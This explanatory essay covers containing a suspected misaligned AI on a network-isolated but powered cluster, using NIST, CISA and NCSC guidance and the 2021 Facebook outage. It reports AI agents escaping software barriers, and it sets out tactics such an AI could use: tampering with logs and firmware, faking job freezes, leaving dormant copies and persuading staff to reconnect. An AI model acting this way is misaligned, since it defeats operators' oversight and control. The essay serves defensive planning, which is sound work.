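# What an AI cluster can still do after its network is cut but its power is left on

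## What it means to isolate an AI cluster and leave it powered

An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips, servers and storage on one site, with internal networks fast enough for them to work as one system. Companies use clusters to train AI models and run the finished models for customers. Network isolation means cutting every data link between a cluster and the outside while leaving its internal networks and power on. An operator or a government might do this if they suspect that the AI running there is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend and would not accept.

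Cutting the cluster's outside connections keeps the AI away from other people's computers, but its chips can still compute and its disks can still store data. How much the AI can still do depends largely on which connections remain inside the building.

### The four zones and the links between them

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal agencies, released it in July 2026 as the first public draft of SP 800-239. The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling equipment and the staff to a separate project, so the plan below covers only the machines.

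The computing zone holds the servers and their accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. A connection such as NVLink joins the chips within a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand joins servers across racks. These links carry heavy traffic during training because each chip works out corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their corrections before they can continue. According to Guo and Tomlinson, such networks have to scale to tens of thousands of accelerators. If the whole cluster is on one site, none of this traffic has to leave it.

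The data storage zone holds training data, models and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) saved at one point in training. Servers constantly read from this zone and write to it. The zone also exchanges data with outside systems, and cutting the external links stops only that exchange.

The access zone connects the cluster to the outside world. Users and administrators log in there, customers' requests arrive there, and dedicated machines move large datasets in and out. Isolation mostly affects this zone.

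The management zone runs the software that assigns jobs to servers, checks identities, monitors the machines and keeps the logs. It also connects to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that can control the server even when the main processor is off. The BMCs are on a management network separate from the networks that carry the AI's work. Administrators can use this network to restart a server, change how it boots and update its firmware, the low-level software in a device's chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. All of this still works after isolation for any person or program that has the credentials.

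| Link | After network isolation |
|---|---|
| Chip to chip within a rack | stays |
| Server to server across racks | stays |
| Server to storage | stays |
| Management network to the BMCs | stays |
| Customers' and users' connections | cut |
| Transfers to and from outside storage | cut |
| Remote administrators' connections | cut |
| Links to other data centres | cut |

The last row needs explaining because some companies now train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train together in near real time. Cutting off one of those sites would take its chips out of the joint run. The other sites would stay connected, possibly with copies of the same model, and the operator would have to decide about each of them separately. These links may also bypass the gateway that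 customers use, so an operator who closes only the access zone may leave a fibre link in place.

Many of the people who understand a cluster work elsewhere, and isolation cuts off their remote access too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. Adler was talking about routine separation, and the trade-off is different in an emergency, but somebody would still have to travel to the machines.

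### Isolation, stopped jobs, deletion and power-off

Isolation is easy to confuse with three other measures, each of which leaves something different behind.

Stopping jobs means ending the programs in which the AI runs while leaving the machines and their networks up. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). (An agent is a running copy of an AI model that acts through software tools, such as by running code or editing files.) The company paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI does not describe cutting off a whole cluster.

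A stop order has to reach the right program, and somebody has to give it. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot over a connection that was supposed to be restricted. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* that the monitoring system raised an alert within about 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work as expected. People were unsure whether to end the experiment, and it ran for roughly two and a half more hours before somebody stopped it by hand. A month earlier OpenAI had written that its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Stopping is harder still on a cluster where the AI may have reached the management zone, because the stop order travels through software that the AI could have altered.

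Deleting a model removes its weights from storage but may leave checkpoints or copies saved under other names. It also leaves the copy already loaded into the chips' memory, which keeps running until somebody ends the job. Any changes the AI has made to firmware remain too.

Cutting the electricity supply stops all computing, which makes it a much stronger measure than isolation. Shutting down a server's operating system is not enough, because the BMC stays live as long as current reaches the board. Even cutting the power does not remove malware, since it leaves the disks and firmware unchanged. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

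Isolation leaves more running than any of these. The jobs continue, the weights stay in storage and memory, and the management network still works. In emergency planning, this is a holding action, which stops harm from spreading and gains time without removing the cause. Neutralisation removes the threat itself, so that the operator can lift the restrictions without restoring the danger. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases his framework for such emergencies on this distinction. He defines containment as targeting what an AI needs in order to operate, including data centres, networks and power, and counts it as a success even if the AI survives in a confined state. A hostile system under containment "may still be operational", he writes, and lifting the restrictions before neutralising it brings back the original danger.

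Gruetzemacher also considers leaving networks disconnected indefinitely after the power has come back. He thinks this might contain a rogue AI, but expects that the AI would probably keep quiet and that people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. His framework is theoretical and not based on an actual case, and his example covers whole networks and the devices in people's homes. The reasoning still applies to a single cluster, where an isolated AI could be silent because it was harmless or because it was waiting.

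### A cut cable and a blocked connection

There are two ways to keep a cluster off the internet, and people use the same words for both. One, which engineers call an air gap, is to break the physical path, for example by unplugging the fibre. Nothing running on the cluster can then restore the connection, though a person with access to the cables can.

The other kind is software-enforced isolation. Operators leave the cables connected and use rules in a firewall, a router or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps a program apart from the real one beneath it) to control which traffic may pass. They like this method because they can apply it in seconds, limit it to one workload, keep monitoring remotely and undo it if the alarm is false. OpenAI uses "network isolation" to mean controls of this kind, which restrict risky workloads' access to the internet and to its other internal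 networks. The company says it designed them so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself open a way out.

Isolation that depends on a rule can fail if the rule is misconfigured or if any service it lets through is insecure. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report on a conference speech by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan, applies this point to OpenAI's July incident. Vaughan complained that the barrier between the models and the internet was a setting that read "internet off" on a shared cloud computer, not an unplugged cable. The models got past it through a single overlooked service.

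OpenAI has since gone further with the same method. In October 2026 it announced that its most advanced models would train without live internet access and practise on an "offline world" of saved web pages. A configuration error at the edge of that offline world had allowed the September escape, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI halted frontier training, repaired the fault and resumed on 1 October. During the halt, it had teams of its own agents attack the barriers. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. They did break out of virtual machines, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports, and OpenAI says it has fixed the faults involved. The company's own testing therefore supports treating software barriers as a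 serious obstacle to a capable model, but not as equivalent to physically disconnecting the network.

According to ynet, OpenAI says it cannot disconnect the infrastructure altogether because running experiments and supervising them both require outside connections. This is a reasonable position for a working laboratory, but a weaker one when the cluster's AI is already under suspicion, because the outside connections are then the danger.

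A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, a compromise between a normal network connection and none at all. In the Computertrends account, Vaughan pointed out that the US nuclear regulator requires either a diode or an air gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications. Even complete physical separation can leak small amounts of data. In *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, Dellinger (2026) accepts this possibility but ranks it well below more pressing dangers.

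### How much of the cluster the AI might control

Vaughan's second rule for critical systems was never to bring AI inside the isolated network. An air gap protects against an AI on the outside, but in an isolated AI cluster the suspect AI is inside the gap and can use the equipment there.

Planning for that case starts from the assumption that a capable misaligned AI may control some part of the cluster, and that the operators do not know how much. It might control only the servers its own job runs on. It might also have reached the storage that holds other models and old checkpoints, or the software that assigns jobs. At worst, it might control the management network, which would let it restart machines and rewrite their firmware. Guo and Tomlinson give this assumption some official backing by listing AI agents as "insiders", alongside employees and contractors, because agents act on their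 own within the system. According to Computertrends, Vaughan claimed that in July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of one of the company's clusters, but this is a second-hand remark from a conference stage and therefore weak evidence.

The operators cannot rely on monitoring and logs to tell them which machines the AI controls, because both run in the management zone, which may itself be compromised. They should not assume the worst case either. No check performed with the cluster's machines would be reliable if the AI controlled all of them, while leaving the cluster on would pose little risk if it controlled none. The suspicion could also be mistaken. The useful plans cover the wide range of cases in between, where some of the equipment is uncompromised but nobody is yet sure which.

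Inside the cluster, such an AI would have four things to work on:

- **Plans and training.** It could think through what to do when the links return, and use the chips and the stored data to train itself or another model further.
- **Records.** It could alter or delete the logs from which investigators would later try to work out what had happened.
- **Firmware and data.** It could change low-level software, checkpoints or datasets so that its influence outlasts a clean-up.
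- **People.** It could mislead, persuade or pressure the staff on site, who are the only ones able to plug the cable back in.

### What the evidence consists of

Nobody has publicly reported isolating a whole AI cluster because of the AI running on it. OpenAI's measures of 2026 come nearest, but they did not isolate a cluster. The company stopped selected jobs or used software to block its agents' traffic, and it kept its own connections to the infrastructure.

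We have to rely on evidence from related cases. The AI incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence because they involve real models getting past real barriers, but the systems involved all still had an outside connection that could be found. Cyberattacks on other organisations show what intruders do to logs and firmware and how long cleanup takes, but those intruders were people or tools that people controlled. Experiments can measure how often a model succeeds at a task such as deceiving an overseer, but only under conditions the researchers chose. Security standards record what experienced engineers think is worth guarding against, whether or not it has happened.

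Outages are useful for learning how large systems behave when a network fails, but people can read too much into them. When failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

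## Choosing between cutting the network and cutting the power

An operator who suspects that the AI on a cluster is misaligned has options ranging from stopping a few programs to turning off the whole site. The table compares five options, assuming the AI is misaligned and controls part of the cluster. If the AI is harmless, the options differ mainly in cost.

| Option | Harm it stops | What the AI can still do | Evidence that survives | How hard it is to undo |
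|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the suspect jobs only | Whatever those jobs were doing | Act through any copy or job that staff missed, with the outside links still open | Disks and logs; the jobs' working memory only if staff froze or copied it first | Easy: restart the jobs |
| Isolate and leave everything running | Attacks on outside systems, escape over the network, contact with outside helpers | Plan, train, change records and firmware, talk to staff | Everything at first, including working memory, but the AI can alter it | Easy physically: plug the cables back in |
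| Isolate and halt all jobs | The above, plus planning and training if the halt works | Act through altered management software or firmware | Disks and logs; working memory if staff froze the jobs instead of ending them | Moderate: resume frozen jobs, or restart from checkpoints and lose the work since the last save |
| Isolate, switch off the AI chips, keep storage and monitoring powered | The above, plus any large computation that survived the halt | Run small programs on the storage and management servers, and change the data there | Disks and logs; the chips' memory is gone | Harder: restart and check every AI server |
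| Switch everything off | All computing on the site | Nothing until the power returns | Disks and firmware, including any changes the AI made; all working memory is gone | Hardest: restart the whole site in order, with the networks still cut |

Cutting the power erases the working memory of the servers and chips, which holds an agent's instructions, its notes to itself and the results from its tools while it works. The model's weights are not lost, because storage holds a copy and agents do not change the weights by using them. Ending a job also releases its memory for other programs to overwrite, so staff who want the contents have to freeze the job or copy its memory first. A cluster loses much less in a power cut if it sends full transcripts of its agents' work to a separate machine.

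An operator can move down the table at any time, but moving back up does not recover lost memory, which is a reason to start near the top. Preserving memory does not justify staying there, because an AI that is still running can tamper with the evidence in it.

### What incident guidance recommends

*I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* is a checklist from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for victims of ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. It recommends disconnecting machines first. If several machines seem affected, staff should take the network offline at the switch, the device that joins the machines together. If they cannot do that at once, they should unplug the affected machines from the network one by one. They should power machines down only if they cannot disconnect them, because powering down destroys evidence in volatile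 memory. CISA also advises victims who can do nothing else at first to copy the memory and disks of a sample of affected machines.

The second revision of NIST's general guide to handling incidents, SP 800-61, published in 2012, follows a similar order, with containment before eradication and recovery. Gruetzemacher models his steps on that revision. NIST has since issued a third.

The consultancy Sikich recommends leaving a machine on but disconnected, unless ransomware may still be encrypting data. In that case, it recommends switching the machine off as quickly as possible. This is only one firm's advice, but the exception matters for an AI cluster. Cutting the network doesn't stop a program from doing harm locally, and everything an isolated AI did would be local.

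The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, besides ending the agent's process, staff may need to quickly restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

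That last measure makes sense because an agent usually has two parts: a program that carries out actions and a model, often on other servers, that selects them. If staff cut the link between the two, the program has nothing to carry out. An isolated AI cluster may contain both parts, in which case cutting its outside links leaves them connected to each other. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises organisations to separate the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model where possible. In a cluster built this way, staff can also cut an internal link.

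The NCSC also grades network restrictions on a four-level scale. At the top level, Turner reports, an agent has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. This resembles an isolated cluster, but the NCSC intends it for risky work that is isolated from the start, using tools and information that staff downloaded in advance. When an operator isolates a cluster in an emergency, whatever is already inside stays there, which may include things the AI has put there.

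### Where the guidance assumes malware that does not think

CISA warns that intruders may read an organisation's messages to find out whether anyone has noticed them. It advises staff to coordinate by telephone or another separate channel, because intruders who learn of the plan may spread further or set off ransomware widely before the network goes down. The advice also applies to an AI that might be able to read the operator's email or chat, so staff should plan the cut through a separate channel.

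But the intruders in that case are people working remotely. Once staff pull the cable, the intruders lose contact with the malware, which can then only follow the instructions it already has. If the intruder is the AI itself, the reasoning happens inside the cluster and continues after the cut.

The usual advice is to leave a compromised machine on to preserve the evidence in its memory, which carries little risk when the malware can't come up with a better plan overnight. The advice is weaker when the suspected program can read that memory, work out what investigators would look for and change it.

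The checklist also tells responders to keep track of machines that seem unaffected so that they can give them lower priority. This makes sense when restoring a business after ransomware, because the attackers have to reveal the attack to collect a ransom. A capable AI would have good reason to make its most useful machines look clean, so responders should not leave machines until last just because they look normal.

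Removing a suspect AI also differs from removing ransomware. CISA advises responders to kill known ransomware programs and delete what they leave behind. The operator installed the AI on purpose, so no list of known malicious programs would include it, and it may be working with valid credentials.

The NCSC's advice comes closer to the problem, warning that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. In an August 2026 NCSC statement on the recent incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, described some of the models' conduct as "human-like deceptive behaviour" and said that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough. But the interim advice is mainly for organisations running agents in environments they control. Cutting the power works only if the AI cannot interfere with the switch, and it may be able to interfere with one operated by software.

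### Why leave the power on at all?

Gruetzemacher's rule is that a contained AI may survive until people neutralise it, so an operator might feel free to leave a cluster running while its outside links stay cut.

Whether a cluster can safely stay powered after its network is cut depends on what went wrong. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, many agents might interact too fast for people to intervene, though none of them is working against the operator. Breaking the connection between them stops the problem. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the ones that halt trading in a falling stock market, because people can reset them quickly. A cluster with this kind of fault can stay powered fairly safely, since nothing inside it is trying to exploit the extra time.

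An adversarial AI adapts to the response. Gruetzemacher expects it to make itself hard to neutralise, for example by leaving dormant copies behind or by deceiving and persuading the people trying to remove it. Letting the AI survive in containment is then acceptable only on a condition that gets harder to meet the longer it runs. His argument gives an operator good reason to keep the links cut, but no reason to keep the chips running.

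Gruetzemacher has a reason to be cautious about cutting power, which he puts at the top of his ladder of responses. The power cuts he has in mind would hit public infrastructure and interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Switching off one AI cluster would cost its owner money and deprive customers of a service that some may depend on heavily, but it would do far less harm than shutting down a national grid. He puts measures confined to a single facility in his lowest class of response.

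Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that if AI systems are contained to data centres, shutting them down is "relatively technically straightforward". The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their paper is mostly about how governments could halt AI development, and the remark comes from an appendix on emergencies. They contrast this situation with an AI that has spread to personal computers, which they are not sure anyone could shut down. They do not compare cutting a cluster's power with cutting its network, but if shutting down is so simple, why would anyone leave a suspect AI running?

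One argument for leaving the power on is that the operator may not know whether the AI is still contained to the data centre. If it has already copied itself elsewhere, the working memory of its agents may be the best evidence of where the copies went. Cutting the power immediately would stop the copy that staff know about but might destroy the information they need to find the others. This argument is strongest when the cluster has no independent transcripts, and much weaker if reliable logs have been going to a separate machine all along.

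A power cut, like a network cut, only contains the AI, which responders must still neutralise. Gruetzemacher expects even a disabled AI to start running again by default as people relax the containment. If responders cut only the power, he says, they might need to disconnect the networks before restoring it. He also suggests that AI data centres could have a special "safe mode" for restarting, in which staff could run diagnostics before returning to normal operation.

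The suspicion might also be wrong. In that case, freezing a job for an hour is a smaller mistake than restarting a whole site. Staff who fear making a major mistake may hesitate to act at all, and they are more likely to act if they can start with a less disruptive step.

These are good reasons not to start by cutting the power, but they don't justify letting the AI go on computing for days. Staff can freeze the jobs before copying memory, and they can search other sites for copies whether or not this cluster is on. They also have options between full operation and cutting the power. Barnett and colleagues list chip kill-switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that a data centre could apply. In their preliminary ratings, control at this level faces no technological hurdles, but staff can use the kill-switches only if their cluster has them installed.

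When the suspicion is serious, the most defensible order is to cut the network, freeze all jobs, copy the memory investigators need, and then switch off the AI chips. Staff can keep storage powered while they copy it, if they can protect it from changes, or they can switch it off and read the disks on clean machines. If they cannot confirm that the freeze worked, they should not wait for a perfect copy of the memory before cutting power to the chips.

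Some operators might prefer to leave the AI running so they can watch what it does. This can be reasonable when the suspicion is weak or the fault looks accidental. But it is a poor way to clear a capable AI of suspicion, because seeing no misbehavior proves little and the AI can keep computing while they watch.

### What each side gains from an hour of waiting

Whether a stopgap such as network isolation is worth continuing depends on what people do, and what the AI can do, in the meantime.

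In an hour, the operator's staff can:

- copy memory, disks and logs that would otherwise change or disappear;
- bring in specialists, or get them closer to the site;
- search other data centres and outside accounts for copies of the AI;
- look for an innocent explanation of the alarm;
- collect clean software and replacement equipment for a rebuild.

If the AI is still running, it has the same hour to develop its plans, tamper with the records, firmware and stored data, and try to influence the staff. It may alter or delete the logs before anyone has copied them, or find out how much the investigators know.

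Leaving the power on helps the staff most at the start. Once they have copied the memory of the chosen servers, keeping those servers on preserves little more of the original evidence, and they only need to wait for the specialists to arrive once. The AI has opportunities to act for as long as the chips have power, and it can run many copies at once without getting tired. An hour of waiting may therefore help the staff more than the AI at first, but probably helps the AI more by the second day.

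Freezing the jobs improves the tradeoff of leaving the power on more than any further network measure could. If the freeze works, the AI gains little or nothing from the next hour, and staff can keep investigating. But if the AI has altered the software that reports on jobs, the freeze may appear to have worked when it hasn't, so staff need a way to check it from outside the cluster.

Each hour without a network also costs the owner money, because customers have no service, and the pressure to reconnect grows. Gruetzemacher writes that in national emergencies, the damage from containment grows if neutralisation takes a long time. The damage is smaller at a single company, but the people who have to resist the pressure to reconnect may be the ones losing money.

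Nothing on the staff's list removes the AI, so isolation without a plan for neutralising it only postpones the decision.

### Setting a time limit and deciding when to cut the power

Gruetzemacher's rule for adversarial cases is to keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. This is a sound rule for deciding when to reconnect the network, but it does not limit how long an AI may keep running while disconnected. The operator needs a separate deadline for cutting the power, and should set it no later than when the network is cut.

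In the September incident at OpenAI, staff were uncertain after the automatic stop failed. If they had had a deadline after which the default was to end the experiment, they would have ended it despite their uncertainty. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx, commenting on the NCSC's advice in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, compares an agent to a user who never asks permission and says someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

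A reasonable deadline for cutting the power depends on how long the work that needs power will take. Suppose specialists need four hours to reach the site and three more to copy the memory of a sample of servers. The deadline is then seven hours, even if other staff need ten hours to search the company's remaining sites for copies of the AI, because that search can continue with this cluster switched off. If the people on site already know how to copy the memory, the deadline falls to three hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that much of the wait may come from a lack of preparation.

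A deadline like this is the longest staff should wait when a cluster seems stable. It should be much shorter if the jobs are still running, and staff may not have time to wait at all if they have good evidence that the AI controls the management network. They can wait longer if they have frozen the jobs and an independent measurement confirms it.

The power should go off at the deadline unless a named person has extended the deadline. That person should have to write down which task remains, why it needs the power on, and when the new deadline is. "We need more time to understand the situation" is not enough, because it will still be true seven hours later.

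Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should fail safe, disconnecting if it is compromised. For an AI cluster, the clock that tracks the deadline for cutting the power and the switch that cuts it should therefore be independent of the cluster, and staff should be able to operate the switch by hand. He also proposes that restarting large power plants after an emergency shutdown should require two people with physical credentials. The same rule would suit restoring power to an AI cluster, but one authorised person should be enough to turn it off.

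Some signs should make staff cut the power before the deadline:

- **An outside link that they cannot close.** This is CISA's own condition for powering down. If data is leaving the site and staff cannot find the cable quickly, the isolation has failed.
- **Heavy power use after a halt.** Chips that should be idle are drawing current as though they were working. An electricity meter that does not report through the cluster can reveal this. Barnett and colleagues include external measurements among their ways to monitor a data centre, and warn that software monitoring may be easier to subvert.
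- **Changes that nobody ordered.** Servers restart, accounts gain new powers or firmware changes without an instruction from staff. Any of these suggests that something else is using the management network.
- **Destruction in progress.** Programs are deleting or encrypting logs, checkpoints or other stored data. This is the case in which Sikich would switch off ordinary machines too.
- **Loss of independent monitoring.** The outside meter or separate log recorder stops working, and staff cannot quickly find an ordinary fault.
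- **An unauthorised attempt to reconnect.** Somebody on site tries to restore a link or extend the deadline without approval, whatever reason they give.

If the sign is weaker, such as one odd log entry, staff should freeze any jobs that are still running and investigate. If they cut the power for every anomaly, they will soon ignore the rule. But they should act on a serious sign without waiting for proof that the AI caused it, because finding proof may take days, and the AI could use that time.

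An AI could exploit these triggers by deliberately provoking a power cut to erase incriminating evidence from its working memory. The triggers should stay anyway, because losing evidence is better than leaving a hostile AI in control of the machines. The best protection is to copy the most important memory first, starting with that of the agents that raised the alarm, and to move the copies off the cluster immediately.

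## Estimating what keeps running and how much work it can do

How long an operator can leave a suspect AI powered on depends partly on how much the AI could do in that time. To estimate this, the operator needs to know which of the cluster's services still work without outside links and how much computing power the AI could use.

### What fails and what continues

Most of the services a cluster needs will survive isolation only if they run on site. Guo and Tomlinson place the domain name system (DNS), which turns a machine's name into its network address, in the management zone alongside job scheduling and identity checks. A cluster built that way keeps all three when the network is cut, but one that runs them from head office or rents them from a cloud provider loses them.

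| Service | If it runs on the site | If it runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Staff and programs log in as before | New logins fail; programs already signed in may carry on until their credentials expire |
| Name lookup | Machines can find one another | Machines find only the addresses they have saved |
| Clocks | Servers stay in step with a local time source | Clocks slowly drift apart, which muddles the logs and can eventually break logins |
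| Software licences | No change | Some commercial programs stop, perhaps after a grace period |
| Job scheduling | Queued jobs keep starting | Running jobs usually continue, but new ones don't start |
| Software packages | Programs can install whatever the local copy holds | Programs have only what is already on the machines |
| Datasets | Training and searches continue | Jobs that stream data from outside stall |
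| Cooling and power controls | Pumps, fans and breakers work normally | Remote supervision ends; local controllers may keep to their last settings |

The failures in the right-hand column are not a dependable second barrier, because a job that has already loaded its model and data may not need any of these services for days. An AI with administrator rights might also be able to set up local replacements for any that the job does need.

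The same failures can be worse for the staff than for the AI. A technician who arrives after the cut has to log in, which is impossible if the sign-in service is outside the cluster, while the AI's jobs keep running. Operators need emergency accounts that work without any outside service, and they should test those accounts with the network disconnected.

The cluster also will not stop soon for lack of maintenance. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in such dense installations fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can stop a training run that has been going for weeks. Owners therefore install software that detects the fault, works around the broken machine and resumes the job. This software keeps working while the cluster is isolated. Without spare parts, the cluster would shrink slowly as machines failed.

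Cooling needs the most care. If it failed, the chips would have to slow down or shut off within minutes, and some might be damaged. Before an emergency, the operator should find out whether the cooling controls need an outside connection, and whether any program on the cluster can reach them.

### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook (now Meta) accidentally cut all its data centres off from one another and from the internet in 2021, while they still had power. The company at first attributed the outage to a faulty configuration change to the routers that carry traffic between its data centres, and said there had been no malicious activity (Facebook, 2021).

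A day later, Facebook (2021) published a fuller account, *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check the available capacity of the company's backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

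Then an automatic safeguard made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller facilities at the edge of its network, and the company had programmed them to stop advertising their location to the internet if they lost contact with the main data centres. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, but the whole backbone was down, so they all stopped advertising. The servers kept running, but nobody outside could find them or look up Facebook's other machines by name.

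Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network. Their out-of-band network, a separate route meant for emergencies, was down too. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had stopped working because they depended on DNS. Employees also lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges no longer let them into their offices, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

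So Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter by design, and the company had chosen hardware and routers that are difficult to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures further delayed work on the machines. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook's engineers raised the load gradually. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts. Facebook does not say why, but their servers probably had few user requests to answer. If every service had come back at once, the surge in traffic could have caused new crashes, and the jump in power use could have endangered everything from the electrical systems to the caches, which hold frequently used data for quick access. The engineers had practised restoring load gradually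 in "storm" drills, in which the company takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

If an operator plans to isolate an AI cluster, the emergency route to the machines must not depend on the links that staff will cut. The same applies to the doors, the radios and the list of whom to call. Staff should also look for safeguards that react automatically to a lost connection, since a response that is harmless on one machine may cause trouble when thousands make it at once. If staff later resume frozen jobs, they should do it in stages.

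Facebook concluded that its strict physical security was worth the slower recovery. The case for strict security is stronger on an AI cluster, because locks that delay a legitimate engineer also delay anyone the AI has persuaded to reconnect a cable. The operator should keep the locks as they are and prepare the access procedures in advance.

### How much computing an isolated AI would have

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rough measure of how much work an AI could do is the number of tokens it could produce:

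tokens produced = share of cluster controlled × model copies × tokens per second per copy × seconds

A copy here means one complete set of the model's weights, loaded across a group of chips. Each copy can serve many agents at once, and its tokens per second are the total for all those agents.

An illustrative cluster with 100 megawatts (MW) of power for its AI servers has about 71,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip. If each copy of the model occupies 8 chips, the cluster can hold about 8,900 copies. At 5,000 tokens a second each, the copies together produce 44.5 million tokens a second. In 72 hours, an AI that controlled the whole cluster could produce about 11.5 trillion tokens.

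The table gives the result for smaller shares and for a three-hour limit, and a rough dollar value that assumes a price of $10 per million tokens.

| Share controlled | Chips | Tokens in 3 hours | Tokens in 72 hours | Value of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71,000 | 480 billion | 11.5 trillion | $115 million |
| 10% | 7,100 | 48 billion | 1.15 trillion | $11.5 million |
| 1% | 710 | 4.8 billion | 115 billion | $1.15 million |

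All of these inputs, including the price, are assumed rather than measured on a real cluster. An operator can replace most of them with better figures. Purchase records give the number of chips. The AI gateway, which directs customers' requests to servers, can track how many tokens those requests consume, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Its records from before the alarm therefore show what the cluster produces in ordinary use.

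Errors in the technical inputs affect the total less than uncertainty about how much of the cluster the AI controls. If each chip needs 2 kW once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, the cluster has 50,000 chips and the 72-hour total falls to 8.1 trillion tokens. If a larger model needs 32 chips per copy and each copy is no faster, the total falls to a quarter. But the share that the AI controls could be anything from a single server to the whole cluster, and the operator is less likely to know this than any other input. The operator can still control how long the chips run. Cutting their power after three hours instead of 72 reduces the total by 96 per cent, whatever the other inputs are.

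*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, put the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day, at the prices the company charges customers. That is $7,200 over three days, so the $1.15 million of AI work from one per cent of the illustrative cluster could supply about 160 such researchers for that long, and the whole cluster could supply about 16,000. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, and one per cent of the cluster could supply only about 17 people at that rate.

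This comparison is loose because customers also pay for the text a model reads, which the formula leaves out. More importantly, the price of tokens reflects what people will pay for them, not what an AI could achieve with them. Most of the agents used by OpenAI's researchers have someone to direct them and discard bad results.

The total also doesn't show the limit on each agent's speed. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, a copy can support 100 agents, so the AI could run 8,900 agents on one per cent of the cluster or 890,000 on all of it. In either case, each agent would write about 13 million tokens in 72 hours. Extra chips allow more agents but don't make any one of them work faster, so work that must be done one step at a time gains little from a larger share of the cluster.

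### Planning

Planning needs very little computing. A single agent could write thirteen million tokens, or roughly ten million words, which is far more than any plan for what to do once the links return would require. Confining the AI to one per cent of the cluster therefore hardly limits its planning, although it greatly limits what it can train.

It is less certain whether its plans would be any good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle a long project with no fixed score to aim at. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central question of each of two unpublished AI research papers. For each question, they had $3,000 of model usage, extra money for AI chips, and full access to the web. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer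 would. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents managed their time badly. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after a small, weak experiment, and never fundamentally changed course again. Each spent less than half its budget for using the model, although both could see how much was left.

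The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its draft to another AI agent that acted as a referee, and in fifteen rounds the referee never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text without fixing the weak experiments.

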